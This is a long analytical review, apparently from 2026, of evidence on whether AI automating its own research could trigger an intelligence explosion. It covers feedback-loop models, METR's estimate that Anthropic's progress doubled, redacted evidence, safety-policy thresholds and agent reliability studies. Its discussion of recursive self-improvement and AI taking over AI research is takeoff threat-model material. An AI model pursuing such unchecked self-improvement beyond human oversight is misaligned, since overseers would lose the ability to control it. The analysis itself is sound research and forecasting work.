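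The model also omits the months it takes to train a new system and growth in chips, data and human staff. Some of these omissions make an explosion look less likely than it is. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. This loop can help make growth explosive even if software improvements alone can't. It is probably slower than the software improvements, because it requires selling the AI's services, building chip factories and waiting for customers to adopt AI.

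### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from two growth rates. If research effort has been growing steadily for a long time, *r* is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. So if both triple every year, *r* is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues settle on that figure. They use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls to a third each year. For effort, they use estimates that each year staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. But they also list other estimates of software progress, which give very different values of *r* if effort triples each year.

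| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5× | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3× | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5× | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10× | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Evidence from other kinds of software is also divided. In 2024 Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers. This shows that β is above zero, which every model in this debate already assumes, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1.

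All of these estimates describe periods when researchers and computing power grew together. In a software-only explosion, AI researchers would multiply while the number of chips stayed the same, so *r* may be lower than these estimates.

### Two forecasts that use the loop

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published a takeoff forecast alongside *AI 2027*. They estimated how long human researchers would need for each step from AI that codes as well as the best engineers to superintelligence. They then divided each estimate by an assumed research speed-up, which was 5 at the start, 25 once AI surpassed the best human researchers, and in the hundreds or thousands later. A step that would take people ten years takes less than five months at a speed-up of 25. In the scenario, the whole sequence takes most of 2027.

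These speed-ups were largely judgements, and the forecast is very sensitive to them. The team's new model, published in December 2025, put fully automated coding about three years later, mainly because the team expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model also gives a larger role to "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. Dates can quickly move back, as Lifland's did when he recently returned to 2027. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential takeoff models as thoroughly as they test climate models, which seems reasonable when changing one parameter can move a forecast by years.

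Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 paper for Forethought that *r* may well exceed 1, in which case AI could produce an explosion without additional chips. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how large the explosion would be, allowing *r* to range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In their model, the explosion slows as software approaches its limits. It would still be too fast for a regulator who needs three years to write a rule, but it is much smaller than a speed-up of hundreds of times.

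### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Epoch AI has estimated that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments limits AI companies more than a shortage of researchers does. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the project would go maybe five times faster with ten times the computing power.

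That guess implies that adding researchers without adding chips would speed up progress relatively little. If ten times as many chips and ten times as many researchers would together make progress ten times faster, and the chips alone account for a factor of five, then the researchers alone account for a factor of two. If each further tenfold increase in researchers also doubled the pace, a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips would speed up progress only eightfold. In the worked example, λ would fall from 1 to 0.3, so with β = 0.8, *r* would fall from 1.25 to 0.38. Each doubling would then take 41% longer than the last, instead of 13% less time.

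One person's guess is not strong enough evidence to rely on so heavily, and attempts to measure the effect haven't settled the question. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked at how AI companies changed their spending as the prices of labour and computing power changed. Their data suggest that researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips if all experiments count equally, but not if experiments have to keep growing with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or at least ask managers how much faster work would go with twice as much of each.

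More efficient software may also ease the bottleneck. If training a model of a given ability takes half the computing power, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. This helps only if researchers can learn what they need from runs that use less computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past software improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones, which suggests that software progress could stall if computing power stopped growing. Another explanation is that companies were buying more chips every year, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that suited large runs. If chips had been scarce, they might have found methods that suited small runs.

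### The time it takes to test an idea

Even with plenty of chips, a test takes time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that this limits how much intelligence can speed up discovery. He models a researcher who picks the best available idea with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *f* of the ideas would work, the chance that the next test succeeds is

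*q* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

Suppose *q* is 0.1 for a person and 0.9 for a superintelligent AI. If a tenth of the ideas would work, the person succeeds on 19% of tests and the AI on 91%, so the AI makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. The AI's advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or 9. In Luuk's simulations, the advantage ranged from 1.8 on an easy problem to 8.9 on a hard one.

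Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect a fast takeoff. If the problem is easy, people also solve it quickly, so intelligence adds little. If the problem is hard, intelligence helps a lot, but it doesn't shorten the necessary tests. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory compared with a computer, even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed about 96 times as long to finish.

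The ceiling of 9 comes from assuming that people already pick the best idea a tenth of the time. If they pick it once in a thousand tries, the same formula gives a ceiling of 900. Even a ninefold speed-up would turn ten years of research into 13 months. The simulation also leaves out how one discovery can build on another, so an AI that invented a cheaper test in the simulation would gain nothing from it.

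Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, where tests can be fast and run in parallel. AI research is mostly digital, but some of its tests are training runs that last weeks. His argument therefore applies more to an AI that designs drugs or batteries than to one that improves AI. This fits the view that software could move very quickly while the physical world lags behind.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord raises a related problem for the most extreme forecasts. AI capability can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time for each round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the accelerating case above, the eleventh doubling would take three months. If developers need three months to train each successor, and each successor doubles efficiency, later doublings also take three months and efficiency grows 16-fold a year from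 then on.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. For instance, efficiency might double in one three-month generation, triple in the next and quadruple in the one after that. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, since a run that needs half the computing power can finish in half the time. That would speed up the loop, though few people expect each cycle to take only hours. Whether AI improves 16-fold a year or faster makes little practical difference to a government that needs years to prepare.

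### Whether the loop can sustain itself now

The standard model describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is today, while people still do much of the research. They look at what happens when a company's best model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

By their figures, raising the index by one point requires software that is about 15% more efficient. If *r* is 1, sustaining that improvement takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore keep going without more people or chips only if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15%.

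The estimate of the actual effect starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required AI to make research roughly ten times as productive.

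In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself and would need to be five to ten times stronger to do so. Most of the difference could come from how much of the fourfold gain is real. Cunningham's team thinks that figure is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those figures replace the fourfold gain, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

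However, these calculations average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness was probably rising. Suppose AI had made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and 4 times as productive after all sixteen. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last six would be more than 16% per point, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed makes this more plausible, though a doubling doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without more chips.

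The threshold also depends on *r*. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, *r* is about 2 and the threshold falls to 7%, so even the 9% estimate would exceed it. But that rate is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because software alone would then raise the index by about 15 points a year, roughly the whole recent increase, leaving nothing to attribute to growth in computing power.

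In a July note on an earlier version of the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. METR concludes that none of the proposed bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it, so nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimates make it doubtful that the loop was self-sustaining for most of the period since early 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about 2027.

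### Rising costs and friction

Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a different case against an imminent explosion. According to Noahpinion's summary of their essay, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

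This is evidence of diminishing returns, but diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. In the worked example with β = 0.8, each doubling takes 74% more research than the last but still arrives sooner, because the number of AI researchers doubles. Ideas keep getting harder to find right up to the explosion. Whether progress accelerates depends on how fast the research required for each doubling grows compared with how much the better AI contributes.

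More copies of an AI may contribute less than the model assumes. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* examines experiments in which many agents work in parallel. He finds that they can get through many problems faster, but that adding agents quickly stops helping with harder problems. If AI research consists mostly of moderately difficult tasks, doing them faster could strengthen the loop, but if it depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs, a million copies of an AI that can't make them may be no better than a thousand.

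The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects similar friction. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that models will become central to their own development and that the next few years will bring destabilising changes. But he argues that as companies add computing power and agents, more of the effort goes into repetition and waste. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

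In the standard model, this means that *R* grows more slowly than *S*, so acceleration requires *r* to be further above 1. For example, if doubling *S* raises research effort by only 41%, *r* has to exceed 2. Lambert's prediction of linear progress is less reassuring than it sounds, because whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured. A straight line on the Epoch index would fit his prediction, but it corresponds to task lengths doubling every few months, so AI would still be very different within a few years.

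### AI research as a checkable field

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon get much better at AI research because that work resembles the fields where AI has improved fastest. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he points to mathematics, where a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI reported that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. He argues that wherever computers can check answers and AI can practise thousands of times, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best of them within a few years.

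AI research has some of the same features. Researchers can check whether a new method lowers the cost of training, and many improvements come from persistent trial and error and from connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and doesn't need nights or weekends off, so each automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. He also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many training exercises as companies have now.

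The comparison is strongest for tasks whose results can be checked quickly and with little computing power. If an AI rewrites a piece of code to run faster on a chip, it can time the result in seconds. A new design for the whole model is harder to check, because its advantages may appear only in a large training run. Choices about what to investigate are even harder to check. Mathematicians don't have to wait for a training run to check a proof, but in AI research, 50 times as much thinking won't produce 50 times as much progress if the experiments can't keep up.

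It is also unclear how far gains in AI research would carry over to other work. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson asks whether being intelligent means having a few general ways of learning or knowing a great many particular things. If it is mostly knowing particular things, an AI could become superhuman at mathematics and coding without becoming much better at running a hospital, and developers would have to train it separately for a vast range of jobs.

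One model by Cunningham and colleagues separates the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that most of the economy relies on. AI needs only the narrow abilities to speed up AI research, so those could accelerate while the broad ones did not. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. But it might not stay narrow, because a system that is excellent at improving algorithms could discover one that lets AI learn a new job from a few examples, as people do.

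## Evidence from inside AI companies

Models of the feedback loop need a figure for how much AI speeds up AI research today. People at AI companies are best placed to supply one, because the companies have models that outsiders can't use and records of the staff and computing power behind each model. Until late 2026, outsiders depended mainly on what the companies chose to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, gave the public a closer look at one company.

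### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR's list of the data it received, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, gains in training efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of which staff produced which improvements. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

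Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's test results and on researchers who could explain them. Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of Anthropic's internal models finished training between July and October 2026. Thezvi notes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept improving at their old rate. But the newer internal models also scored well above the old trend, which makes a lasting acceleration more plausible than a single jump.

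### The estimate of a doubling

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement on everything they saw, including evidence they can't publish.

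The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Brinsa explains that when METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic was making nearly three years of progress every year.

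When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025. Suppose its scores rose by 10 points a year before then and by 19 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of 1.9. If the normal rate for the earlier period was 13.5 points a year, Anthropic is now improving at only 1.4 times the normal rate, and part of its apparent acceleration is recovery from a slow period.

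Data from elsewhere give this explanation some support. Epoch's public index has risen at roughly the same rate since 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen at a similar rate. However, the indexes may not measure quite the same thing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on difficult mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's index most closely because he thinks programming skill matters more for starting a feedback loop. So far, the doubling has been found at only one company and mostly in one kind of work.

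*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's reasons why its figure could be too high or too low. The index emphasises tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Models also score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests, which makes further gains hard to measure.

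### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. If a company triples its training compute every year before and after October 2025, that growth can explain steady progress across both periods but not an acceleration. Training compute could be the cause only if its growth had also sped up, and METR had the records to check whether it had.

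Other causes are harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. It still attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80%, to AI. METR confidently excluded only one alternative cause, so this estimate relies on its judgement about the rest. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share.

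The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, so AI's contribution depends on how large that increase is. If Anthropic is improving at twice the old rate, AI adds 0.8 of the old rate, and without AI Anthropic would be improving at 1.2 times the old rate. If Anthropic is actually improving at 1.3 times the old rate, AI adds only 0.24 of the old rate. Two people can therefore accept METR's percentage and still disagree threefold about how much AI is contributing.

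The interviews suggest that AI helps by writing code, which lets researchers try far more ideas. One researcher described experiments that nobody bothered to run before because coding each one would have taken a day or two. People still direct the work, and METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon might.

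More ideas need more experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

pace of software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

*L* is research labour by people or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research, including experiments. If AI doubles *L* and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. But a company whose researchers have twice as many ideas to test has a strong reason to give them twice as much computing power. If it does, progress becomes twice as fast, and the extra labour alone accounts for less than half of the increase.

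This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can expand its experiments without speeding up the growth of its main training runs. One could fairly credit AI for the extra experiments too, since researchers would have had fewer ideas worth testing without it. But that matters less for predicting what happens next, because new models can multiply research labour within weeks, while a company that wants more chips has to buy them or take them from other uses. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends partly on a supply of chips that can run short, which makes an explosion driven by software alone less likely. His argument assumes that Anthropic expanded its research computing roughly in step with AI's help. Anthropic could settle whether it did by publishing how much computing power its researchers used each month.

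### Why twelve times as productive is not twelve times as fast

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much more productive the best internal model made them. The average in October was about 12 times, which The Indian Express says is double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, two of its reasons are that people answered with little effort and that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated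 answers to surveys like this.

Even if AI did multiply research labour by twelve, software progress on the same chips would be only about 3.9 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula. Doubling the pace without more chips would take about 3.5 times the labour. A large gap between the gain employees feel and the company's actual speedup is therefore normal, and the polls can't show which of the lower figures is right.

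Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions but has a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and every project needs a fixed amount of code. If AI makes coding instant, she can finish twice as many projects, so she produces at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise would mean she is also writing more code per project, some of which may add little. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a model of this kind to infer that researchers' total output has more than doubled. He adds that others at METR disagree and that no one else has checked the mathematics.

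### From "not yet" to "about two"

Anthropic's public statements had suggested a smaller speed-up. Its public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

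The later figures came from system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR then got 1.9, which was higher than the Haiku figure because it included newer unreleased models.

Anthropic's position in September and METR's in November are closer than they sound. A speed-up of at least 1.5 is compatible with a doubling but doesn't establish one, and 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 all fall within METR's confidence interval. Anthropic was judging whether the evidence showed a factor of 2, while METR gave its best estimate of the factor. Newer models also raised the estimate. Neither the difference in question nor the higher estimate means that Anthropic's research must have suddenly sped up during the autumn.

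The distinction matters because Anthropic has committed to thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, goes further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

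An estimate that could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 can't establish whether a company has passed a threshold of 2. A company allowed to wait until it is sure could pass the threshold long before it acts, while one required to act as soon as passing is plausible will sometimes act unnecessarily. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide in advance which mistake is worse.

### The share of research that Claude leads

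Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and errors in the ratings could distort the trend.

Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates these data and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line gives similar dates. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by about 4 percentage points a month, it will pass 50% in early 2027 and reach 90% around the end of the year. But shares of this kind often follow an S-curve. If the odds of Claude leading a piece of work grew by the same factor in the next six months as in the last six, the share would exceed 90% by February 2027. It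 could also stall at 40% if the remaining work is the kind that Claude is bad at.

A high share doesn't necessarily mean fast progress either. Suppose Claude does 26% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. The research then takes 74% as long, so it goes only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would also have to make people about 1.5 times as fast at everything else. If Claude's share rose to 90%, though, the research could go ten times as fast. This may be why people who focus on the rising share are more alarmed than people who focus on the results so far. Both calculations leave out time spent waiting for experiments, which would reduce the gains.

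### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI bases this claim on its own measurements. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

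Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's data, people had to intervene in over half of the system's successful tasks that took four to eight hours. How much this matters depends on what intervening involves. Suppose the system completes ten tasks that would each take a person six hours. If checking or correcting each task takes one hour, people spend 10 hours on work that would have taken them 60. If they have to understand each task thoroughly before they can tell whether the system has gone wrong, which might take five hours per task, they spend 50. Neither figure includes time lost on tasks where the system fails.

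Naam reads OpenAI's record on real research tasks as flat in 2026, even though test scores kept rising. One possible explanation is that better scores on tidy tests aren't carrying over into research. Another is that people tend to give a system harder work as it improves, which could keep its success rate flat even if it has become much better. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same sample of real tasks.

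Even a rising success rate would not show how much the tasks matter. Researchers can most easily delegate work with clear instructions, and they would otherwise have skipped some of what they delegate, such as an extra chart or tidier code. A company could hand thousands of such tasks to AI every day and still wait just as long for a better training method. Progress speeds up only if AI does the work that was holding progress back, or frees people to do it. METR's interviews include an example of this, the experiments that researchers used to skip. OpenAI's count of completed tasks can't show how common such cases are.

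### What outsiders can check

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the index scores but not the evidence that would best show what caused the acceleration or whether it will continue.

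Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details are commercially valuable and would show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised that in the coming weeks a report would give Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its safety policy.

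McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of training methods. It is weaker for figures such as how much of the staff growth came before October 2025, which would help outsiders judge the alternative explanations without helping rivals much. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to look fast to investors and careful to regulators.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. None of this suggests that METR's estimate is dishonest, but the public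 has to rely on one organisation's judgement. METR itself says this reliance is greater than would be ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

### Who changed their minds

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration without a large increase in some input other than computing power, because research gets harder and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the team thought a substantial acceleration had happened. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts earlier after the report. These changes deserve some weight because these people had examined the question closely and given reasons for expecting less.

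By contrast, thezvi says he made only minor changes because he had already expected fast progress. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That conclusion holds only if the speed-up itself keeps growing. The doubling could instead be one of the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

METR looked for obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data and computing power for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of significant ones and thinks there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis, outsiders can't tell whether METR found good evidence that the obstacles are weak or merely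 lacked good evidence that they are strong.

Whether Anthropic's progress keeps accelerating matters more the further ahead one looks. If the company stays at twice its old rate, progress that would have taken five years will take two and a half. If its speed doubles again after a year, the same progress will take a year and nine months, only nine months less. But progress that would have taken 20 years at the old rate would take ten years at a constant doubled rate, and less than three and a half years if the speed kept doubling annually.

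## Evidence from how AI is used in the economy

METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed applies to one company's models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because hospitals, banks and factories change at their own pace. The future they describe in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, still includes AI far more advanced than today's, but not superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as it is usually described.

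### Four stages and their delays

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages through which AI research affects the economy. Researchers develop methods that make models more capable, and companies turn the models into products. People then start using the products and find out what they are good for. Finally, organisations rearrange their work around the technology.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the transcript of a keynote Narayanan gave in July, applies these stages to software engineering. Language models changed programmers' work only after companies built coding agents around them. Many programmers then tried "vibe coding", describing a program and largely trusting whatever the AI writes. They have since learned that software a business depends on needs more careful methods. Narayanan says the last stage has barely begun, even in software engineering.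 He speculates that if agents could one day write ten million lines of code without bugs or security holes, each team might have them build its own software, and the world might no longer need software companies. He expects any change on that scale to take decades.

Narayanan's main precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with electric power and left everything else alone, and the gains they expected didn't come. The real advantage of electricity was that they could send power wherever they needed it, and so arrange the machines in the order of the work, along an assembly line. This layout took 40 years to develop, because it also required new ways of training, hiring and dismissing workers, and new labour laws. Narayanan thinks companies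 that hope to put an AI agent in an employee's place are repeating the owners' mistake.

Slow adoption can also hold back the earlier stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars. Better cars could drive in more places and collect more data, which made the next cars better. But safety required each round to be only a little more ambitious than the last, so the process took decades.

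### Why they say AGI is not a milestone

Even if advanced AI arrives in 2028, the world may not change that year. In an essay for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had unmistakably worked and affected the war at once. There is no similarly clear test for AGI. An AI that can search the web and run code could meet many definitions of AGI, and could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program, yet still fail badly at many real jobs.

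They also don't expect a sudden shock to employment. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people move to tasks it can't yet do, so what counts as "better than humans at most valuable work" keeps changing. They don't expect the first country with AGI to dominate the others either, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI and the knowledge spreads quickly.

This is a good argument against expecting the whole economy to change on the day of an announcement. It is weaker against someone who cares about AGI because it could take over AI research. That would happen inside a few companies, and delays in factories or hospitals would not prevent it.

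In his July keynote, Narayanan allows for this possibility, saying the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He gives recursive self-improvement as one possible cause. He takes that prospect seriously but says he isn't very worried about it, because no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. His condition would be clearer if it were about speed, since fast progress without a discontinuity could also make a 40-year precedent a poor guide.

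### Reliability

Narayanan's team at Princeton has studied one obstacle at the product stage in detail. An agent that often succeeds can still be hard to use, because nobody knows which attempts will fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and handling files, and served 26 simulated airline customers from another test, τ-bench. The researchers had dropped the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors.

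Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The team then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with faults such as timeouts in a fifth of the agent's calls to its tools. Afterwards the team asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. Twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score, from 0 to 1, averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

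Accuracy climbed over the two years, but reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87.

If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

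(2*p* − 1)²

The measure is 1 if all five attempts at a task end the same way and 0.36 if one differs from the other four. The agent with the best overall reliability scored 0.83, so on roughly 18% to 27% of tasks it must have succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A company that tested it only once on each task could not have identified those tasks.

The agents' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. When the researchers compared a task the most accurate agent had solved with one it had failed, its confidence was higher for the solved task 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. So an employer can't rely on having people check only the answers that agent is unsure about.

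Reliability varies less than accuracy across agents, but the difference looks smaller when both are measured by their distance from a perfect score. Between the worst and best agents, the failure rate falls from 83% to 20%, about fourfold, and the distance from perfect reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, more than twofold. The team also had to correct its consistency formula, which had given zero to every task on which the five attempts didn't all agree. The corrected scores are higher, but the overall trend remained. The study's two tests are a narrow sample of the work people might give to agents, and it doesn't include the strongest models of autumn 2026.

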